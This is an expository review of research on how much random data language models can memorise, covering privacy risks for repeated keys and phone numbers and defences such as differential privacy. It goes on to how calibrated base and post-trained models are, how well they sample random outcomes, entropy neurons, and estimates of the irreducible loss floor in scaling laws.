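At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the 122 random bits of a version-4 UUID takes about 34 parameters. A random ten-digit phone number, at 33 bits, takes about nine, and a 256-bit key takes about 71. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold at most 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), enough for about 236 million UUIDs if it stored nothing else. A real model would hold fewer because it also needs its parameters for grammar, common facts and its other abilities.

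The 8-billion figure is an extrapolation from models at least 400 times smaller, though some evidence supports it. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict how well an attacker could tell whether a passage had been in a model's training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were within four points of the measured scores.

### When the data exceeds the capacity

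Morris and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can memorise only a tiny fraction of its training text word for word. By the same measure, the 5% noise in Ru and colleagues' experiment was roughly fifteen times what their models could store.

When a model is trained on more random data than it can store, it may memorise none of it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested this on adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays fixed. In one run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, training cut the loss on unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. A predictor that knows only the format could get no lower than 704 bits, and the adapter did not bring any training sequence below that in 16,000 steps. It had learned which tokens to expect and how often, but no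 measurable part of any sequence.

In ordinary text, a model can learn patterns that many passages share instead of storing each passage. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on carefully deduplicated web pages. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise. With large enough datasets, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than new passages.

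### Why other estimates are lower

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same approach with random labels and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their model reads four random tokens and must return a random label, one of 115 possibilities. Only the label's roughly 6.8 bits count as stored information, although the model also has to tell apart inputs that carry 27 bits. By contrast, in the 64-token sequences of Morris and colleagues, every token counts as stored information and also helps to identify the next one.

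Song and Ye also trained very small networks, with about 5,600 to 21,000 parameters. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Both are common ways to discourage memorisation. They were studying how networks shift from memorising arithmetic to calculating it, and they needed the figure to compare model sizes in their own set-up. They describe it as storage achieved, not as an upper limit. No experiment has yet shown how much each difference contributes to the gap.

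Training time makes a large difference to how much a model memorises. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 showings of random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and searched extensively for the best training settings. They measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets.

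| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter | Parameters per UUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | 3.5–3.8 | 32–35 |
| Basareh and colleagues | A random object for each subject and relation | 2.0–2.2 | 56–60 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | At least 2.0 | At most 61 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences, most of them shown rarely | 0.5–1 | 122–244 |
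| Song and Ye | A random label for each four-token input | 0.8 | 155 |

In a real training set, the number of times a string appears usually limits memorisation more than the model's capacity does. Few strings appear a hundred times, let alone a thousand.

### Copies and model size

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured memorisation of ordinary text. The researchers gave GPT-Neo models the beginning of a passage from the training data and checked whether the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens. The share of passages continued exactly rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, over a range of 2 to 900. The models did reproduce some passages with only a few copies, but rarely.

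These percentages come from a sample in which the researchers deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages. To check that the models were not just guessing well, they also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

A bigger model has more room, but that alone does not explain why it needs fewer showings. Song and Ye found that the number of passes a small network needs depends mostly on f, the share of its capacity that the data would fill:

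passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f).

Memorising data that fills a tenth of the model's capacity takes about 37 passes, and data that fills half of it takes about 3,100. The same data fills a smaller share of a larger model's capacity, so the larger model memorises it in fewer passes. The constants are specific to the experimental set-up, and the formula was fitted to measurements rather than derived. The reusable attention heads that Nguyen and colleagues describe could also explain why larger models memorise faster, since the larger models in their study kept getting faster for longer. Both effects could operate in the same model.

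Memorisation depends on how often a string appears relative to the rest of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, test questions and invented biographies, some with UUIDs, and repeated each item between 0 and 256 times. Given the same number of copies, models trained on the smaller dataset memorised an item better. Models could also forget items that appeared only early in training.

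Repetition also harms the model's general performance. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) varied the number of times documents were repeated while keeping repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens. General performance was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model did only as well as one trained without repeats using about two-thirds of the computation. This is probably because a medium-sized set of documents is large enough to fill much of the model's capacity and recurs often enough for the model to store it. A few documents repeated very often take up little capacity, and a great many documents repeated once or twice are almost as useful as new text.

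### From population statistics to individual facts

A birthday is as arbitrary as a random digit, but a model may need to recall it in response to many different wordings. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented people with unique names and gave each a date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. A program wrote their biographies from varied sentence templates. The researchers tested the models on wordings they had not seen for that person, so a model could not pass by repeating a stored sentence.

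The models first learned how common each value was in the population. Their loss then stayed for a long time at the entropy of those values, the lowest loss possible without knowing anything about any individual. The models began to connect names with facts only after this plateau. The plateau corresponds to the guessing phase on random strings, and a model has little chance of getting beyond it for a fact that appears only once.

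The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau the models were learning to attend to the name when predicting a fact. Without that attention, an error on a birthday mostly changes how the model handles irrelevant words. To test this explanation, the researchers copied a fully trained model's attention patterns into a new model, and the plateau disappeared.

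Uneven data shortened the plateau. If some people appeared much more often than others, the models learned the recall mechanism from those people and could then use it for everyone else. Too much unevenness made the models slower to learn facts about people who appeared rarely. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population combined the advantages of uneven and even data, and the models ended up with more knowledge than under any fixed mixture the researchers tried.

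As soon as the models could recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it, although with less confidence than for people who were. Before that, they had correctly fallen back on the population frequencies. Later training on new people quickly damaged recall of the old facts, well before the models had learned many of the new ones.

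### Keys, phone numbers and other private strings

A secret that appears once in a huge training set will usually leave too faint a trace for anyone to recover, but this is not guaranteed. Copies are the main danger. An access key in a public code project that many people have duplicated is at much higher risk than one in a single forgotten file, and its randomness does not protect it. Speicher and colleagues point out the irony that the strings that are hardest to guess are also the ones that models memorise most readily when they recur. (At a given entropy per token, longer strings did take longer.)

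A partly stored string can still be a risk if it is short. If a model has retained 20 of the 33 bits in a phone number, an attacker has about 10,000 candidates left, which a computer can list instantly. Retaining 20 bits of a 256-bit key still leaves 236 bits unknown, far too many to search.

Companies often train existing models further on their own records, and a model can then memorise a string from relatively few copies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into this kind of training data between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded the address or number. LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B produced at least half of the values that appeared 10 times in the data, which the models had seen 30 times over three passes. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only at 50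 copies. VaultGemma-1B, whose developers had used privacy protection in its original training, did not reach it even at 50 copies.

Differentially private training gave the best protection. It limits how far any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. Noor and colleagues could not extract any values from models trained this way, even with 50 copies, although the models lost varying amounts of accuracy. Limiting the size of the updates without adding noise only raised the number of copies needed in some models. Carlini and colleagues had warned that differential privacy does not prevent memorisation of heavily duplicated data, since its guarantee covers single examples. The result at 50 copies is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that the method would protect a string with thousands of copies.

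Developers can also remove duplicates before training. Removing duplicate documents will miss a key or phone number that recurs in many different documents, so developers need to search for the string itself. Speicher and colleagues suggest that training a model on new random keys might make it forget old ones in the same format, but this training would also make the model memorise the next real key faster.

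## Are a base model's probabilities right when the next token cannot be known?

A model stores only a small part of its training text. For most birthdays, identifiers and coin tosses, it has no stored answer and can at best give a probability. Researchers have checked these probabilities by comparing confidence with accuracy over thousands of questions, and by asking models to draw samples from distributions that are known exactly.

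### Why training should remove overconfidence

Take a large set of yes/no questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. The average loss is

−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.004 bits.

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on all these questions, its loss would fall by 0.033 bits per question, to 0.971 bits. This would require no new knowledge about any of the questions.

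The loss falls by the same amount when there are many possible answers, each with several wordings. The model multiplies the probability of every wording of its most likely answer by 0.643, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This lowers the most likely answer's probability from 70% to 60% and raises every other answer's probability by a third of its previous value.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation of calibration on this kind of correction. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given simple family would lower its loss. The relevant adjustments here raise or lower the model's confidence in its most likely answer, based only on how high that confidence is.

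### Which steps are proved

The argument starts with a theorem that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when none of these adjustments lowers its loss on them. More generally, the model is close to calibrated exactly when these adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

The second step assumes that next-token training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker result. If small networks can express a set of adjustments, then those adjustments can barely reduce the loss of the best network in a slightly larger class, where "best" means lowest loss. Real training might not find that network. Still, the assumption is fairly modest, because it does not require the model to be the best possible overall.

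The third step is to ask whether the adjustment is easy. To become less confident in "Paris", a model has to change the probability of its first word, when the answer might still be "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence. So it has to estimate how likely it is to end up answering Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it receives this estimate at every point in the answer, but they do not prove that a model would learn the circuit in training.

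By this argument, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. The argument does not extend to answers that follow written reasoning (chain of thought), because the model often cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. It also does not cover models trained with rewards, because they no longer minimise cross-entropy.

### Fifty answers to each question

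To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four collections: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

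Each prompt began with five example questions and answers. The researchers drew 50 answers to every question at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities, and grouped the answers by meaning. To group them, they used a program that compared final results for short mathematical answers, and another language model for trivia and facts. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They then compared this confidence with how often the largest group was right.

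Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a single sentence. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A small model that got most SimpleQA questions wrong also usually had low confidence in its answers.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer some answers over others, then made calibration considerably worse.

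Chain of thought made even base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, leaving them underconfident. The most common answer to a GSM8K question was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the 50 samples. Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder competition problems.

The researchers also tested the conjectured part of their argument. They trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without any reasoning, the distribution of each model's final answers to GSM8K questions. The original model was well calibrated where an adapter could do this accurately and poorly calibrated where it could not. This held across the 15 combinations of model and answer style, although they came from one model family and one set of questions.

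The result has three limits. First, the questions have to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on a collection of popular misconceptions. Second, developers have to stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, as they usually do with language models. People often train image classifiers past that point, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident. Third, the result covers only the answer the model gives the highest probability. Predicting a random digit with 16 equally likely values requires the whole distribution to be right, which the theory does not guarantee.

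### After post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can worsen calibration. It plotted GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, and the post-trained model's lay further away. The post-trained model had not lost knowledge, since it averaged 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, compared with 73.7% for the base model.

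Tests on newer open models show the same change on a larger scale. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On 22,267 factual questions, post-training raised the error from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. After post-training, such errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects (10 to 10,000 Wikipedia views a month), where a model's confidence should be lowest.

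Part of the overconfidence may come from the conversational format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user gives the same answer.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of the text a model generates with its loss on human text, which should match if the model is calibrated. By this measure, unlike in the results on questions, instruction tuning reduced the error in most model families, though the error seemed to increase in Llama 3. Both results can hold if a base model's long passages become too random, because a narrower distribution will bring their entropy back down even though it makes short factual answers overconfident.

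Studies of recent commercial models mostly measure the confidence that a model states in its answer, which need not match its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stated confidence is the better calibrated of the two in post-trained models. The results vary a great deal:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) | GPT-5.6-sol, Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time; Fable 5 was close to calibrated |
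| *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | Average errors of 0.12 to 0.13 on proofs, but up to 0.75 at some confidence levels |
| *Beyond Calibration* (2026) | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Better calibrated on trivia than on logic, where Claude's error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards |

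*ConfidenceBench* (2026) included questions that nobody could know the answer to. Strong models usually gave these the minimum confidence of 25%, which stood for "I don't know", although their guesses were right far more often than one time in four. So post-training does not always make a model's stated confidence too high when the answer is unknowable. Larger models within a generation were better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

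### Calibrated and still wrong

A model can be well calibrated without predicting well, for example if it ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency. Errors on different questions can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives heads a 60% probability for two coins, when the true chances are 50% for one and 70% for the other. If the test uses both coins equally often, heads occurs 60% of the time overall, and a calibration plot shows no error. Yet the model's loss is about 0.03 bits per toss higher than if it gave each coin its true probability.

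Trivia questions cannot expose this kind of error, because each has one correct answer and nobody knows what probability a perfect predictor with the model's information would give that answer. If the prompt instead describes a coin toss with a stated bias, the bias gives the right probability for that single prompt.

### Coins and random numbers

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of open models for a random integer and computed the exact probability of every possible reply, so the results contain no sampling error. Each reply's probability includes the probability that the model stops after the number, because otherwise the probability of 1 would also cover longer replies that begin with 1, such as 17.

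The measure of error is the total variation distance, the share of a model's probability that would have to move to other outcomes to match the true distribution. A perfect match scores 0. If the task is to pick a whole number from 1 to 30 uniformly at random, a model that always gives the same number scores 0.967.

Several base models came close to uniform. OLMo-2-7B was at a distance of 0.063 from uniform, and its most likely number had a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if all numbers were equally likely. Others were much less even, with Qwen2.5-1.5B at a distance of 0.498. Base models also gave the first and last numbers in the range only 30% to 60% as much probability as the average number in between.

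Post-training made the distribution less uniform in all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-4B went from 0.135 to 0.966 and put more than 99.9% of its probability on 17, which had slightly less than a uniform share in the base model. Post-training changed Qwen3-1.7B's most probable number from 17 to 15. Post-trained models almost never gave the first or last number, and they avoided multiples of 10, which the base models had not done.

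A base model's probabilities can be non-uniform and still correct, because the model is trained to predict human text. Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. If people also favour 7 when they write down "random" numbers, the model minimizes its loss by favouring 7 too. To find out how much of the bias this explains, researchers would have to count passages containing such numbers in the training data, which these studies did not do.

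The same may apply to coins. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. This error is harder to explain by the habits of human writers, because the prompt gives the correct probability. Post-trained models did slightly better, especially for coins that always or never land on heads.

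The models made much better use of examples. Three earlier flips in the prompt brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, though even 100 did not close the gap. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among possible biases, and has seen k heads in n flips, gives the next head a probability of

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

After three tails in a row, for example, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 1/5 if every bias of the coin was equally likely at the start. The models' predictions changed in roughly this way, but they started with a higher probability for heads than for tails and gave less weight to older flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from the starting probabilities. Models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters did about equally well.

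Next-token training may explain why examples work better than a description. Log files and tables contain long runs of a random process's output but rarely state the probabilities behind it. To reduce its loss on such text, a model has to estimate the distribution from the earlier values.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama-3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for sequences of ten random integers from 0 to 10. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. Base Llama-3.1 also produced three repeats most often, while every post-trained version most often produced none. Avoiding repeats makes the overall frequencies look more even, but it makes each number easier to predict from the ones before it.

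West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their move probabilities. A perfectly random player breaks even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and Meta's post-trained version lost 50 more than it won.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A post-trained model may describe a distribution accurately but fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to reply A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It replied A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its replies. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 when the model drew one outcome at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out the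 probabilities in a single reply.

Jang and colleagues then compared base and post-trained models on five stated distributions. The table also includes two of Ansari's pairs, and all its figures are total variation distances.

| Task | Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random integer from 1 to 30 (Ansari) | OLMo-2-7B | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Random integer from 1 to 30 (Ansari) | Gemma-3-4B | 0.14 | 0.97 |
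| Five stated distributions (Jang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Five stated distributions (Jang and colleagues) | Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Five stated distributions (Jang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did better but were not reliable. All three missed both of the uneven five-way distributions by 0.30 or more.

Two further experiments suggest that instruction tuning itself causes the decline. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was built from the same base model with much more next-token training, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base. The researchers also added varying amounts of the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's weights to the base model. For OLMo-2, the distance rose from 0.24 with none of the difference added to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it.

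These results fit awkwardly with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises cross-entropy, and it did little harm to calibration in their Mistral test. But OLMo-2 first got worse at drawing from distributions after supervised fine-tuning, before DPO and reinforcement learning brought the distance to 0.44. The example answers may explain this. A fine-tuned model learns to match the distribution of those answers, and if other models wrote many of them, the answers to requests for a random number may repeat the same few numbers. The model would then be calibrated to its fine-tuning data but still be a poor source of random numbers.

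More recent models have the same difficulty. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 post-trained models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 draws each. When every draw was a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply, where it could take earlier draws into account, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions. A test with 1,000 draws can detect quite small deviations, but many of the deviations were large. In a practical task, GPT-OSS-120B was asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer in a random position. It put the answer in position C 54.6% of the time and in position A 4.5% of the time.

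*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) includes a log in which Llama-3.1 had to produce a 1 with probability 0.75. In its written explanation, the model correctly divided the numbers from 0 to 1 into two intervals at 0.75, but its next step was to "choose a number that falls into the first interval". The method needs a random number, and the model picked the likelier result instead.

Changing how tokens are sampled from the model fixes little of this, because the probabilities are already wrong. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from one of GPT-4o's more lopsided predictions would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The best method they tried without further training removed only 19% of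 the error.

They then trained the model with a reward for matching the distribution. For each prompt the model produces a group of draws, and a draw with outcome x receives

2 × [target probability of x − share of the other draws that gave x].

If 68% of the other draws are heads when the target is 0.5%, another head scores −1.35, so training makes heads less likely. Giving every draw in the group the same score would not work, because the training method subtracts the group's average and every score would become zero. After training, the model gave heads 4.1%, still about eight times the target, but it also improved on kinds of distribution that were not in the training set.

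### Neurons that adjust confidence

A model's confidence depends partly on a few neurons in its last layer, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In a transformer, a step called LayerNorm rescales the final internal vector to a standard size, and a matrix then turns it into one score per token. In GPT-2 Small the vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on any score.

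Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks the rest of it, and all the token scores move closer together. This makes the model less confident without changing which token it ranks first. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, halving their scores changes the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, and the probabilities become 75% and 25%.

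To check this explanation, the researchers fixed individual neurons at their average activity and measured how the loss changed, then repeated the test while preventing LayerNorm from responding. Preventing the response removed much of the effect for entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

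One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which made the second copy easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its earlier level during the second copy cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) supports this role. It found that removing entropy neurons made models more likely to answer from the prompt instead of from what they had learned in training, though this changed only a few per cent of answers.

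Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies. In Pythia-410M, the less certain a prediction was, the closer it was to those frequencies. When its predictions are uncertain, the model therefore behaves somewhat like the predictor that ignores its context. One of these neurons brought predictions closer to the true frequencies by making common tokens less likely, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

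Removing LayerNorm disables the entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium and briefly retrained the model. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose to 0.034. This fits the idea that entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence, though removing LayerNorm also changes the model in other ways.

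Entropy neurons do not explain the overconfidence of post-trained models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of the same models and finds largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar properties. Some of the information needed for good calibration also survives post-training or can be recovered. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, which mainly changed the late layers, where the model converts an existing internal signal into a stated number. That signal is probably hard to isolate. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), simple linear predictors needed many dimensions of a model's activity to detect when its confidence was wrong, and still explained only 6% to 7% of the variation.

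Entropy neurons also cannot produce the flat prediction needed for a random identifier, because they bring all tokens' scores closer together, not only the digits' scores. Suppose each of the 16 hexadecimal digits scores 15 points above each of 50,000 other tokens, so that the other tokens share about 0.1% of the probability. If an entropy neuron halved every score, they would share 63%, and the model would often predict ordinary words in the middle of a UUID. To predict the digits well, the model has to give all 16 nearly equal scores and keep every other token far below them, so earlier parts of the network must recognise the format. Stolfo and colleagues tested ordinary and repeated text, and how a model sets those 16 scores is still unknown.

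## Can what nobody could predict be separated from what the model has not learned?

A model that gives every hexadecimal digit a probability of 1/16 may be predicting as well as anyone could, or it may be missing a rule that a short program could apply. This prediction is the best possible for the random digits of a version-4 UUID, but for the hash of a message that appears earlier in the text, all 4 bits of loss per digit are avoidable. The model's loss is the same in both cases, and it is well calibrated in both because each digit turns up one time in sixteen.

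Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, describe the same problem with coins. A model may give heads 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Ordinary training data usually has one outcome for each context, and a single toss does not show which explanation is right. They cite a 2020 result by Barber that, without assumptions about the source, nobody can use such data to measure how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. Researchers therefore need more information or assumptions, so some assume a formula for how loss falls as models grow, some compare several models, and some collect a second answer to each question.

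### Extrapolating to an unlimited model

Loss falls as developers make models larger and train them on more text. The usual formula for this is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Researchers choose the constants that best match the losses of real models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the work behind the Chinchilla model, obtained E = 1.69 nats per token. People often read this number as the entropy of text.

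To see how the extrapolation works, suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last and all trained on practically unlimited text, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25 nats. The improvement halves at each step. If this pattern continues, all further improvements add up to 0.25, so the floor is 2.00. If the largest model had a loss of 2.27 instead, the same calculation would give a floor of 2.07, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement moves the estimated floor by 0.07.

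Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a newer estimate in November 2026. They scored models on 96 passages from web pages crawled in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them, and fitted one shared loss floor to 28 sets of models from five families. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a statistical range of 0.260 to 0.352. They lowered the top of the range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss on the same passages. If the best fit is right, that model's loss could fall by only another 5%.

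Counting in bytes lets us compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Pythia's tokens averaged about 4.7 bytes on these passages, so 0.317 nats per byte is about 1.5 nats per Pythia token. That is close to Hoffmann's figure, but the two estimates come from different texts and different tokenizers.

### Why the constant is not the entropy

The fit separates loss that shrinks as models grow from loss that does not, but loss that does not shrink may still be avoidable. Suppose one byte in a thousand is a hexadecimal digit from the hash of some visible text. The true entropy of those digits is zero, but if none of the fitted models can compute the hash, the loss on each digit is 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, at every model size. That adds about 0.003 nats per byte to the constant E, roughly 1% of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimate. E also includes the loss from any other pattern that no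 model of this kind learns, so it is closer to the randomness that remains for a reader with limited computation than to the ordinary entropy.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how a model's loss gets closer to the entropy as its training text grows. A model can use a token n places back only if the training text is large enough for correlations at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. These correlations fade as n^(−β), while the noise in a text of P tokens shrinks as 1/√P, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)).

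A longer context lowers the entropy of the next token. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between this entropy and its limit for very long contexts shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the context length. They measured γ as 0.325 on a collection of simple stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, so on Wikipedia a context ten times longer removes about 46% of the remaining gap. The floor therefore depends on how much context the models can read. The theory also suggests why the loss on hashes stays in the constant. No single token of a message correlates detectably with any digit of its hash, so more data would not make the hash predictable in the way the theory describes.

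Fitted floors can also be too high. An earlier extrapolation for C4, a collection of web text from 2019, gave a floor of 0.437 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured lower losses on C4 passages, 0.430 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.417 for GLM-4.5-Base. Memorisation may explain part of the difference, since newer models may have trained on C4.

A scaling fit gives a single number for the entropy, and even an exact value would combine different kinds of uncertainty. Majumdar divides the uncertainty that remains given the input into a resolvable part and a subjective part. A missing database entry is resolvable because someone could add it to the prompt. The wording of a poem is largely subjective because it depends on taste and has no fixed right answer.

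### Does only one part of the loss scale?

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, propose that only one component of cross-entropy follows a power law. They group predictions by e, the number of tokens that the model ranked above the correct one. Let p(e) be the share of predictions in each group, and Q(e) the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens in that group. If C is the sum of all the Q(e), and q(e) = Q(e)/C, then

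L = −Σ p(e) ln p(e) + Σ p(e) ln [p(e)/q(e)] − ln C.

Yan and colleagues call the first sum error-entropy, the second self-alignment, and ln C confidence. Confidence enters the loss with a minus sign, so training tends to raise it. For example, suppose a model ranks the correct token first in 80% of predictions, with a typical probability of 0.6, and second in the other 20%, with a typical probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.73 nats: 0.50 from error-entropy, 0.01 from self-alignment and 0.22 from the confidence term.

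Yan and colleagues measured these components in 32 models on Wikipedia, C4 and GitHub text. With all the models pooled, error-entropy followed a power law slightly better than the whole loss did, with a goodness of fit (R²) of 0.90 against 0.87 on C4 and 0.72 against 0.67 on GitHub. The other two components showed no consistent trend. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and less in large ones. They say this is why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts.

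The evidence for this is weak. The fits leave out the usual constant term, E, so the fitted loss eventually falls to zero. The usual formula includes E because text has some real randomness, and E alone would make the curve flatten. Results within model families are also mixed. On C4, the whole loss fitted better than error-entropy for both Pythia (0.993 against 0.983) and GPT-2 (0.989 against 0.987). The best evidence for the proposal comes from GPT-2 on GitHub, where error-entropy scored 0.93 and the whole loss 0.07.

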